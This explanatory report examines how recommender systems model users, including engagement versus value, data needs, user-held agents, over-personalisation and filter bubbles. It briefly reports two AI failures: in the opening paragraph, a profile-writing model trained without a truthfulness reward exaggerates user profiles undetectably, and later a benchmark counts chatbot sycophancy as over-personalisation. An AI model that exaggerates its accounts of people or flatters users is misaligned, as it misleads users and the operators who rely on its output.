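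On the Korean data, the trained model scored 0.89 for truthfulness, against 0.73 for GPT-5.1 and 0.77 for Claude 4.5, which had the same instructions but no special training. The exact gap may not mean much, because these were general models from 2025 and GPT-5.1 was also the judge. Training without the reward for truthfulness lowered the truthfulness score from 0.89 to 0.84, but the hit rate at 100 for people's later choices fell only from 73.7% to 72.6%. Exaggerated profiles predicted behaviour almost as well as accurate ones, so a company that checked its profiles only by how well they predict clicks would have little reason to notice the exaggeration.

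### Looking up records when someone asks

Google's Personal Intelligence, which began as a test version in January 2026, connects the Gemini assistant to a person's Google data. Google (2026) says users can connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search in a single tap. The system looks for relevant records when a person asks a question, because no summary of that person could cover everything they might ask.

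The main difficulty is the amount of data. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the model's context window, the amount of material it can process at once, as one million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A person's emails and photos alone often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google calls the solution "context packing", which means finding the useful pieces and fitting them into the window.

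Suppose someone asks for restaurants near their hotel on a coming trip. Gemini first identifies that the answer depends on personal details. It then makes tool calls (requests to other programs) to search recent emails for the booking and look for past restaurant reservations. Part of the search uses embeddings, which let the system compare the meaning of the request with the meaning of stored records, so an email can match even if it never uses the word "trip". The model may search again once it has more information. Finally, it reads the selected records together with data such as earlier chats, searches and YouTube history, and writes its recommendations.

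This process has the same weakness as the retrieval stage of a feed. If the search misses the email in which the traveller changed hotels, later reasoning cannot recover it. Venkatachary lists incomplete retrieval among the system's known faults, along with relying too heavily on a personal detail.

Google first offered Personal Intelligence to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States, according to its *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide* reported that it reached paying subscribers in most of the world in April, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and that free users were due to follow within weeks. *Gemini's smartest image feature is no longer locked behind a paywall* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported in June that eligible free users in the United States could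 have Gemini make images from their photos and interests. An undated Google product page still describes a beta that is rolling out globally, and it adds Nigeria to the three exclusions. Users must be over 18 and have a personal account, not a work or school one.

### Cost, freshness and what a person can inspect

The designs differ in when they do the heaviest computation. Xiaohongshu computes the embeddings of posts in advance but computes a person's vectors on demand from their latest events, so a search can affect the next batch of candidates. Computing on demand limits the size of the model. Versions with up to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) predicted better, but Xu and colleagues judged one with 1.5 billion to be the best compromise between accuracy and speed.

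Meta chooses how to run each specialist separately. Some run on request, with a cache that can reuse an embedding for two hours, and some of the largest run in periodic batches over all users. Together with other optimisations, the cache cut the use of graphics processors for live requests by 79%. Caching works because a person's embedding usually changes slowly, although it changes faster in a week when something significant happens to them.

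YouTube accepts a longer delay. Its model takes about a third of a second per person, which is too slow for a page that is loading, so YouTube runs it in the background and refreshes each person's results every 24 hours. A morning's searches may not affect these results until the next day, though other inputs to the ranker may update sooner. Because the results are computed in advance, the size of the user model hardly affects the computation needed for ranking.

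Personal Intelligence can use an email that arrived a minute ago, if it finds it, but the person waits longer for an answer. Venkatachary explains that the system separates general questions from personal ones and answers the general ones faster. Choi and colleagues, by contrast, build their personas from scratch using data from a fixed period, and leave open how new personas should revise or replace old ones. Until someone solves this, a written profile could easily keep an interest that the person has dropped.

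The order is almost reversed when the methods are judged by how easily people can inspect them. RED-Rec's vectors and Mosaic's embeddings would mean nothing to the people they describe, even if the companies displayed them. YouTube's codes are slightly better, since an engineer could list some videos that share a code to give a rough idea of its subject. Anyone can read a persona and use its list of memories to check where it came from. But correcting a persona would change a person's recommendations only if the recommender used it, and a service could show people a readable profile while ranking their feeds with embeddings.

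Personal Intelligence is off by default, and users choose which apps to connect. Google's *Gemini's Personal Intelligence now in the Arab World* says Gemini "will try to" refer to the sources behind an answer. Users can ask for them if it doesn't, and can correct a mistake by telling Gemini, for example, that they do not like golf. These references are more useful than anything a feed currently offers, but each covers only one answer, not everything the system might infer about the person.

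It is harder to see what happens to the records afterwards. Thurrott reports that Google does not train its models on people's Gmail or Photos. Venkatachary says that Google does not train on either directly, but does train on prompts, responses and the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to produce those responses. On that wording, a passage from an email could enter training if Gemini had used it in a reply.

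### What the reported gains measure

Five of these systems have results from live A/B tests.

| System | Where the test ran | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| RED-Rec, Xu and colleagues | Advertising on Xiaohongshu, one week | Advertiser value +0.89%, advertising spend +0.34% |
| Mosaic, Zheng and colleagues | Three unnamed Meta products | An unnamed main measure, +0.10%, +0.15% and +0.28% |
| TokenMinds, Liu and colleagues | YouTube's page for short videos | Watch time +0.08%, "satisfied engagement" +0.13% |
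| TubiFM, Salle and colleagues | Tubi, one week | Viewing time +3.9% for search, +0.30% for rows, +0.14% for titles (not significant) |
| Teads model, Vernier and colleagues | Advertising on the open web, one week | Click-through rate +2.13% |

The percentages are small partly because each test compared the new system with one that engineers had already spent years improving. On services of this size, even a tenth of a percent can be worth a great deal of money.

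The measures are mostly commercial, so they do not establish whether the improvements benefit the people using the services. RED-Rec's test covered only retrieving advertisements, so it is evidence that the merged history helped the company sell advertising, but it provides no evidence about the home feed. YouTube's "satisfied engagement" comes closest to measuring how people felt, since it gives more weight to engagement that seems to have satisfied the viewer. The personas have only offline results, and Venkatachary reports no measured gains for Personal Intelligence.

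It is also hard to tell how much of each gain came from combining data. The Xiaohongshu test added a source of candidates that introduced language models, several interest vectors and a merged history at the same time. Tubi's large gain in search is hard to attribute too, because the old system already used each viewer's full watch history. Tubi's result for titles also suggests that a better offline score may not lead to more viewing. TubiFM's offline hit rate at 8 was 41% higher than that of the best published method in the comparison, but viewers who got its recommendations did not watch significantly more than those who got the old system's.

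YouTube ran two tests that better isolate the effect of extra data. In one, Liu and colleagues added people's searches to a model that already had their viewing history, and watch time rose by 0.04% in a test on the home page's ranker. In the other, they replaced a model trained on long videos with one trained on both long and short videos. Watch time did not change significantly, but engagement with new videos rose by 0.33% on the page for short videos and by 0.19% on the home page. The clearest benefit was that one combined model needed half the computing power to train that two separate models would have needed, and 31% less to run.

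For someone who watches an hour of YouTube a day, a rise of 0.04% is less than 1.5 extra seconds. The system already had a great deal of data before these additions, so a service with less might gain more.

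## The argument for modelling users more deeply

A few more seconds of viewing is a weak reason for anyone to want a company to know them better. Supporters of deeper models make a larger claim: a system with a fuller picture of a person could recommend what that person values, which may differ from what holds their attention. The argument has four premises:

1. What people engage with differs from what they value.
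2. Richer data and a model of people's mental states can reveal what they value.
3. Revealing it takes more data than services already use.
4. Whoever holds the model will use it for the benefit of the person it describes.

All four have to hold, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Whether engagement departs from value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of people who do things they don't want to do. They start with the example of a party guest who may eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and still hope that the host won't refill it. A host who refills the bowl has mistaken what the guest did for what the guest wanted, and Kleinberg and his colleagues think platforms make the same mistake with engagement.

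Their model divides a viewer into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and counts only system 2's benefit. Each video that system 2 wants is worth v on average, and watching it costs W, the value of whatever else the viewer could be doing. After each video, system 2 wants another with probability q. System 1 is hooked with probability p, and then the viewer watches the next video whether or not system 2 wants it. The authors call p "moreishness". Once system 2 has had enough, further videos add nothing and still cost W each. The averages are

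videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

In each line, the part with q covers the videos that system 2 wants, and the part with p covers those that only system 1 wants. If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 decides not to open the app.

Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the viewer wants ten videos on average.

| Feed (invented numbers) | p | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Benefit |
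|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 10 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| Holds interest for longer, not moreish | 0 | 14 | 14 | 7 |

A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish the very moreish feed from the one that holds the viewer's interest, because both lead to 14 videos. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, viewing rises until the viewer abruptly quits. With these numbers, viewing peaks at 15 videos, where the benefit has fallen to zero.

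Moreishness is not always bad, because gripping videos may also be better ones. Suppose a video's value, v, rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The viewer then benefits most when p is 0.5, watching 11 videos for a benefit of 6. Viewing peaks at nearly 19 videos, when the viewer gets no benefit. Engagement can also be a misleading measure when system 1 plays no part and p is zero. In that case, 20 videos worth 1.1 each bring a benefit of 2, while ten videos worth 1.5 each bring a benefit of 5.

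Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. How often real feeds meet those conditions has to be measured. The model also assumes that only the preferences people hold on reflection matter, although which preferences should count is a hard question.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested a real feed by asking people about the tweets in it. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States through a crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together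 in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

On average, people rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary). But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower than the recent political ones. The ranking also favoured tweets that expressed anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and hostility between political camps, by 0.24. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt angrier, by 0.27, and worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. They also felt a little happier, by 0.12. The researchers had correctly predicted the increase in happiness, but they had also expected people to feel less angry.

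The ranking had a much larger effect on how people used the service. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gathers published and leaked evidence, following a workshop of 18 specialists from platforms and universities. It cites a finding that users whom Twitter kept on a date-ordered feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. The ranking therefore increased use greatly while barely improving people's ratings, which fits the theory well, though the two measures are not on the same scale.

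The audit is limited because its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and because it compared the feeds at only one moment. The ranking also influenced the date-ordered feed, since people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. Participants gave quick answers about each of 20 tweets, which fall short of considered judgements.

A newer study of the same service, by then renamed X, asked people about their values in general. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024. They compared each person's ranking of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, with the values that a language model detected in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values correlated at 0.30 with those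 in posts from the accounts they followed. The correlation was −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm promoted when ranking those posts. In a replication, this second correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch may be confined to Democrats. The mismatch is also indirect evidence about what people want to see, because someone who cares about nature may have good reason to read posts by people who don't.

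Engagement over a few weeks can even be a poor guide to engagement over a few years. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and tests of that length would have favoured the worse feed in both cases.

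Engagement is a reasonable guide to much of what people want, but a poor one in some areas. Politics is the best documented of these.

### Whether a service can work out what people value

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and two co-authors, 2023) argues that predicting behaviour and inferring what causes it are different tasks. A submarine's sonar measures how long sound takes to return. Those times are useless to the commander without physics, which relates them to distance through the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. The paper calls inferring a cause from a measurement "inversion", and argues that behavioural data need it too, with psychology in place of physics.

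They write that "more data alone are not a solution," and their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and has coped by buying only a few small bags. The pantry records that the bags are soon empty and orders larger ones. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but it makes the owner worse off.

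In the numerical model, two viewers can have the same distribution of session lengths but benefit very differently. Suppose each video is worth 3. One viewer wants ten videos and system 1 adds four more, for a benefit of 16. Another wants five and system 1 adds nine, for a benefit of 1. The two viewers' values of p and q are swapped, which leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. Even with a million sessions from each viewer, a platform could not tell from session lengths which of them benefited more.

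Asking people one more question, how many videos they meant to watch, would show whether they stayed on impulse, if they answered accurately. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing the time people want to spend with the time they do spend. They also suggest experiments with the app's design. If many people leave as soon as a break appears in the feed, they were probably staying on impulse. If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science, gossip is probably more moreish.

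Kleinberg and Mullainathan propose comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought. People may click automatically, but reading an article to the end is usually more deliberate. When the two differ, a service has reason to doubt the clicks. They cite an audit of Facebook in which the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, although people said they valued those posts just as much. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, did not have this bias. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure increased the bias.

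However, people may put effort into responding to content they do not approve of. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give commenting as an example of a more deliberate act, but people also comment to argue. In the study of X, Epstein and colleagues compared the values expressed in the posts people acted on with those people's own values.

| Action on X | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
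| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies were the worst guide to people's values, even though writing one takes more effort than tapping "like". These figures come from only 961 actions by 149 people, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

Answers to direct questions are also biased. Milli and colleagues took about 20 tweets for each person, ranked each tweet by whether the person had said they wanted to see more tweets like it, and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The Facebook audit found the reverse for race and religion. Ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to posts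 from their own group. The most likely explanation is that many people, on reflection, are content to avoid their political opponents but not friends of another race. The pool of tweets was also small and may have contained few civil posts from the other side.

Instead of asking people questions, another approach models the timing of their return visits to judge whether recommendations fit their deeper preferences, as Milli and colleagues describe it. Agarwal and colleagues call this a System-2 recommender in a 2024 paper of that name. The idea is that a gripping but empty video may bring someone back the same evening, while a useful one makes them more likely to return for weeks. A statistical model can separate the two if the effect of impulse fades much faster than the effect of value. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on simulated data. With real people, a lasting habit would be hard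 to distinguish from lasting value, since both bring someone back for weeks.

Many services also use surveys. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already had models that predict how a person would answer a question about a post, such as whether it was worth their time. Only a small random sample of people see the question, and the model predicts everyone else's answers. At one platform, the predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation.

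Predictions that have a correlation of only 0.2 with people's real answers can still help when there are thousands of candidate posts. If the predictions and the answers both follow a bell curve, the top tenth of posts by predicted answer would score about 0.35 standard deviations above average in real answers. That is a worthwhile improvement for a feed, but the correlation is far too low to support claims about what a particular person thinks of a particular post.

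The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Almost everything counts as worth somebody's time, so YouTube has offered answers that go up to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also choose a question because of the answers they expect it to produce. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

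Facebook's tests show that these signals change what people see. In 2020, adding predictions of whether people would say political posts were worth their time cut views of misinformation by 12% over 15 days. In 2022, a model trained on light negative feedback, such as closing a post, raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced inflammatory viral content by 8–10%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term use, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

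Broader benefits are even harder to find. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interaction", it surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and users who had gone six months without it. Most ranking changes are too small to show up in such measures, so a null result does not prove that feeds have no effect. But a company that claims to have modelled what people value would struggle to demonstrate it with anything broader than their opinions of single posts.

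Kleinberg and Mullainathan know of no formal technique that combines psychology and machine learning to solve inversion problems, but they point out that partial solutions can still be valuable. For example, people click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones are lower down. Search engines improved once eye-tracking studies had measured this bias and engineers had corrected for it, without needing a full account of how users think.

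### Whether it takes more data

The case for gathering many kinds of data is clearest when a choice affects several parts of a person's life. *Generating Recommendations From Multiple Data Sources* (Cena, Rapp and colleagues, 2020) describes someone who wants cake because she is sad, but has to limit her glucose and hopes to lose weight by the summer. Her food ratings would show only that she likes cake. The paper proposes a "holistic user profile" that combines interests, mood, health, social connections and behaviour, using data from sources such as phones, wearable devices and social networks.

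They also say that the system needs the user's priorities as well as her profile. The woman's glucose readings and mood are facts about her, but no number of such facts can settle whether cheering her up matters more today than her diet. Somebody has to decide that, preferably the woman herself, and she could state her choice in one sentence.

*What Data is Really Necessary?* (Leysen, Favier and Goethals, 2025) points towards using less data. It studies data minimisation, the legal principle that a service should process only the personal data it needs. For two recommenders that compare items with one another, it looks for the smallest part of each person's film or song history that would keep the recommender at 98% of its usual score. The table gives the share of the histories that had to remain under whichever of three search methods removed the most.

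| Dataset | EASE, the more accurate recommender | ItemKNN, the simpler one |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 49% | 27% |
| MovieLens | 61% | 16% |
| Million Song | 67% | 49% |

Much of what a service stores about a person is redundant for this purpose. The hundredth comedy in a viewing history adds little to the first ninety-nine. In one test, dropping some records even helped slightly. When the researchers built up people's Netflix histories starting with their least popular titles and stopped at the 98% target, ItemKNN scored 0.327 on NDCG, against 0.324 with full histories.

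Keeping the full score rather than 98% of it takes much more data, though. EASE needed about 98% of the data or more in every dataset, and ItemKNN needed between 88% and almost all of it. How much data is "necessary" therefore depends heavily on how much loss is acceptable, and Leysen and colleagues conclude that a universal standard would be difficult to apply. Their method also has to examine the full history to decide what to remove, and it reduces only the data used to make recommendations after training. It could help a company delete old records, but it does not show that the company didn't need to collect them.

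This result is compatible with the case for holistic profiles, because the study removed records of one kind and never tested adding another kind. A single sentence from the user might reveal a medical condition that records of a hundred more films will not.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested adding other kinds of data in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*. Fifteen people downloaded their own records from Amazon, Google and X and gave them to an AI agent, a language model that can read files and use other programs. In one task, the agent used a year of someone's Amazon activity to pick out what they bought in the next three months from a list that included 40 decoys. It put at least one real purchase in its top five in 86.6% of cases. Adding Google searches, Google Shopping activity and YouTube history raised this to 90.0%.

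In the other task, the agent recommended real YouTube videos, and participants watched them without knowing which data the agent had used to choose each one. They said they would want to watch 53.3% of the videos when the agent used YouTube history alone, and 61.6% when it also used data from the other services. About four-fifths of the gain came from videos meant to explore interests that the person had not shown on YouTube, for which approval rose from 45.3% to 58.3%. For videos close to what they already watched, approval rose only from 61.5% to 64.6%.

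The video result is more relevant because it is based on people's judgements rather than their purchases, but it is still weak evidence. The paper describes three conditions for the video task and reports results for two. The purchase task has 351 cases, but they come from the same 15 people over overlapping periods, so the reported statistical significance is probably overstated. The study also compared the agent with the same agent given less data, which doesn't show that it would do better than YouTube's own recommender, which can draw on the behaviour of all its other users.

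Platforms could close some of the gap between engagement and value without collecting more data. According to Epstein and colleagues, X weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. CSMaP's account of the code released in 2023 implied 54 times. On either figure, X gave far more weight to the action that fitted people's values worst. X could change this weight, but nobody has yet tested whether doing so would bring the feed closer to people's values, and Epstein and colleagues present the role of replies as a hypothesis.

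More data also has simpler benefits that do not depend on discovering anyone's considered values, most obviously that users have less searching to do. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts the number of new Twitter posts at about 400 million a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. Nobody could sort through that many posts, so any sensible selection helps, and one based on what a user is looking for this week saves more searching.

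New users benefit too, since records from elsewhere can replace a history they don't yet have. The rise in approval for exploratory videos suggests that established users with a new interest also benefit. People with minority tastes may have the most to gain, because a list of popular songs suits most listeners tolerably but suits a lover of Faroese choral music very badly. Leysen and colleagues found that some people's histories shrank much less than others of the same length, and they suspect this is because those people have varied or niche tastes. If so, limiting every user to the same amount of data would hurt these people the most.

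### Whether the holder will use the model for the user

Everything so far assumes that the company wants to serve people well and lacks only the knowledge to do so. Kleinberg and colleagues make that assumption deliberately, to show that good intentions are not enough. But *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* notes that social media platforms depend on capturing attention to earn advertising revenue.

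In the numerical example, a viewer who wants ten videos will tolerate a feed that leads to 15, and quits only when it leads to more. A company that earns money from each video would like to stop just short of that limit. If it knows only how long sessions last, it has to find the limit by trial and error and will lose some viewers in the process. An accurate estimate of p would let it reach each person's limit without losing them. A well-meaning service could use the same estimate to protect people from their impulses, but another could use it to exploit them more precisely.

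Companies do have some reason to hold back, because they want people to return. The experiments on clickbait and tabloid videos suggest that users eventually leave when quality is low, and Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms give substantial weight to quality in ranking, despite some short-run loss of engagement. This incentive protects people from feeds bad enough to drive them away, but it does much less for someone who would be better off watching 10 videos but will keep coming back to watch 14.

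Wang and colleagues propose that users should hold the model themselves. Rival companies won't share their records with each other, and European law requires the largest platforms to get consent before combining personal data across their own services. But people can download their own data from each company, and EU data protection law guarantees that right. An AI agent can then read all the files together, and the user can add facts that no company recorded, such as that a laptop search was for a present. The agent would then choose for the user among the items that platforms offer.

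Lazar and colleagues made a related proposal in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (2024), with less emphasis on gathering records. People tell an agent in ordinary language what they want and value, and it finds suitable content. Lazar and colleagues see this partly as a way to avoid mass surveillance. A person who can state their values directly may not need a deep model built from their past behaviour.

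Changing who holds the user model does not solve the inversion problem. Kleinberg and colleagues considered a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed for its user, and concluded that without further information it too would have to favour whatever the user engages with. An agent with ten years of purchase records could become very good at predicting purchases that its owner will make and later regret. The agent has an advantage only if its owner tells it things that their behaviour does not reveal.

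The proposal may also replace one powerful holder of user data with another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people who use such agents today generally send their data to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which could then know more about them than any single platform did. Meta already uses conversations with its assistant to choose ads, so an AI provider's interests can diverge from its users', as a platform's can. Wang and colleagues reply that models will increasingly run on people's own devices, and that protected hardware can process data on a server without letting the server's operator read it. Either would help with privacy, but a company could still build a private agent to favour its partners.

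Platforms would also keep control of the catalogue. In the YouTube test, the agent wrote its own search queries, but YouTube's search determined which videos came back. An agent that re-ranks a feed has even less control, because it cannot restore anything the platform's retrieval stage left out. It would also lack the records of other people's behaviour that make collaborative filtering work, although a language model's general knowledge makes up for some of this.

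Downloading records from several companies also takes many steps, and few people could use the resulting files unaided. At most of the platforms in the workshop, only a few per cent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Wang and colleagues regard this as a temporary problem and compare it to copying photos between devices, which people once did by cable and software now does automatically. Their answer seems fair on effort and cost but less convincing on incentives, which better software will not change.

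An agent that people pay for directly would have better incentives than a feed funded by advertising, because its maker would lose dissatisfied customers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan gave their smart pantry this business model, in which the manufacturer profits only if owners like the pantry enough to buy another or recommend it to friends. The pantry still fills the kitchen with Doritos because it can observe only what its owner eats.

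## What counts as over-personalisation, and how narrowness is measured

Over-personalisation means using personal information beyond what serves the person. The smart pantry is an example because, although its records are accurate, it relies on them more than is good for its owner.

Over-personalisation takes two forms. In one, the selection becomes too narrow, as when a film service learns that someone likes crime documentaries and then recommends little else. *Beyond Pipelines* (Abbasi, 2026) uses the word for recommendations so specialised that people see fewer alternatives. In the other form, the system applies personal information where it doesn't belong. Google uses the word this way when it warns that Gemini may make connections between unrelated topics. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery, which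 would be out of place even if the choice of hotels were wide.

A recommendation can be both poorly matched to the request and too narrow. Venkatachary describes a user who likes coffee shops, asks Gemini to plan a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. The interest is real, but it has little to do with the request, and it leaves little room in the itinerary for the rest of the country.

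*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots with memory, also classes sycophancy as over-personalisation. Sycophancy means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. It fits the definition only when something the system knows about the user causes it, because a chatbot can also flatter a complete stranger.

### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and other neighbours

In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, looked forward to the "Daily Me", an online newspaper tailored to a single reader's interests. In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser warned of something very similar, which he called the filter bubble. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, quotes the story that opens Pariser's book. In the spring of 2010, while oil from the Deepwater Horizon rig was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico, two of Pariser's friends with similar backgrounds and politics searched for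 "BP". One got links about the spill on her first page of results, and the other got nothing about it except an advertisement from BP.

In The Marginalian's interview *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser defined a filter bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". The slides for his London lecture, *The Filter Bubble* (Pariser, 2011), list three things that make it new: it is unique to each person, it is invisible, and people do not choose to enter it.

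The BP story is good evidence that two people got different results, but not that either got a narrow set, because each page could have had ten links on ten aspects of the company. Bruns complains that Pariser never clearly defined "filter bubble", so researchers supplied their own definitions. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40 empirical studies and found that they looked for three different phenomena under that name: a narrower range in what the system shows, a narrower range in what people choose, and a hardening of what people want. Someone might see a narrower selection and still choose as widely as before, so a study that finds a bubble and one that finds none may both be right.

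*Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) quotes the most usable definition, which comes from Michiels and colleagues. They define a technological filter bubble as a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, on any dimension, that results from the choices of those involved in the system. Over-personalisation is broader in that it doesn't require isolation from information, as the remark about cosmetic surgery shows. It is also more demanding in that a fall in diversity isn't enough, because a less varied selection can serve the person better.

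According to Bruns, an echo chamber emerges when members of a group prefer to connect with one another and exclude outsiders, which can happen on a mailing list with no recommender. Selective exposure is the habit of choosing information that suits one's existing views. Albert and colleagues cite a distinction between self-selected personalisation, where the user chooses, and pre-selected personalisation, where the algorithm does. In practice the two are hard to separate because the algorithm learns from the user's choices.

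Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular. It can narrow what people see without using any personal information, as a bestseller list does.

Inaccurate recommendation is easy to confuse with over-personalisation. In Google's example, hundreds of photos at a golf course lead Gemini to conclude that a parent loves golf, when the parent is only there for a son who plays. Correcting the mistake solves the problem. A useful test for over-personalisation is whether the result would still be bad if every fact were right. The coffee itinerary is over-personalised by this test, because it is bad even though the traveller does like coffee.

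Invasion of privacy concerns who obtains or reveals information. *Refocusing on Relevance* (2021), a paper on personalised text, lists the improper disclosure or misuse of private data as a separate category among the harms of personalisation. Pariser called personalisation "privacy turned inside out", because it affects what people see of the world rather than what the world knows about them. A company can sell someone's records without personalising anything, or over-personalise a feed using only records the person was happy to share. The hotel remark might be both over-personalisation and an invasion of privacy if somebody else is looking at the screen.

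### Narrower than what?

A feed that covers four subjects is narrower than a newspaper that covers twelve but broader than a magazine about trains. Anyone who claims that personalisation has narrowed a feed must therefore say what they are comparing it with, and there are at least four possible comparisons.

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Researchers can reconstruct one fairly easily, as the 2023 audit of Twitter did. But accounts that post more take up more of the feed. If someone follows 50 accounts that each post once a day and one account that posts 50 times a day, half the feed comes from that one account. Shops and film services have no obvious equivalent, so studies of them need a different neutral alternative. For this, *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) uses a simulated world without recommendations,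 where people choose based on their own imperfect impressions of each item.

Pariser compared algorithms with editors, whose main purpose, he told The Marginalian, is to broaden what people know and care about. Few readers clicked on news from Afghanistan, but they needed to hear about it because there was a war there. He also thought editors took more risks. A system that ranks films by predicted rating will choose a film the viewer is sure to give four stars over a film the viewer is equally likely to give five stars or one, because the second film's average is only three. An editor might recommend the second film anyway. But a newspaper has one front page for all its readers, and its editor doesn't know what any particular reader needs. Pariser thought the best answer, at least for the near future, was probably a mix of editors and algorithms.

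The third candidate is the person's own past range, which Michiels and colleagues use in their definition. It allows for differences in how broad people's tastes are. However, earlier recommendations helped to form that range, and a feed that has been narrow from the start cannot show a decline. Some declines are also harmless. For example, someone buying a house may read about mortgages, surveys and removal firms for three months and then lose interest in them.

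The last of the four is what the person would choose on reflection, if they knew what they were missing. It is the closest to the definition of over-personalisation and the hardest to observe. Surveys can approximate it, but people cannot ask for subjects they have never come across.

Whether personalisation appears to widen or narrow a feed can depend on what the feed is compared with. Suppose a person's personalised feed covers four subjects. Their chronological feed would cover three, an editor's selection would cover twelve, and their feed last year covered six. A researcher would find that personalisation had widened the feed if they compared it with the chronological one, but narrowed it if they used either of the others.

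### Topic entropy and average distance

Counting subjects is a crude way to measure variety, because a feed with nine items on football and one on opera counts the same as a feed with five of each. Topic entropy also takes account of how evenly the items are spread:

entropy = −Σ (p × log₂ p)

Here p is the share of the list that belongs to one topic, and the sum runs over all the topics. The result, in bits, is 0 when every item is on the same topic and rises by 1 each time the number of equally common topics doubles.

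The other common measure uses embeddings and needs no topic labels:

average distance = average of (1 − cos(a, b)) over all pairs of items a and b in the list

Two items whose embeddings point the same way have a distance of 0, and two at a right angle have a distance of 1. Hu and colleagues use the same formula to measure how much a chatbot's answers vary from one question to the next.

In a made-up example, two feeds have ten items each. The distance between two items is 0 if they are on the same topic, 0.2 if they are about different sports, and 1 if one is about council politics and the other about baking.

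| | Sports feed | Mixed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 4 football, 3 tennis, 2 cricket, 1 cycling | 5 council politics, 5 baking |
| Topic entropy | 1.85 bits | 1 bit |
| Pairs on different topics | 35 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Average distance | 35 × 0.2 ÷ 45 = 0.16 | 25 × 1 ÷ 45 = 0.56 |

The sports feed's entropy is the sum of 0.53 for football, 0.52 for tennis, 0.46 for cricket and 0.33 for cycling, which gives it about as much variety as a feed split evenly between 3.6 topics. It is much more varied than the other feed by entropy, but much less varied by average distance because all its topics are close together.

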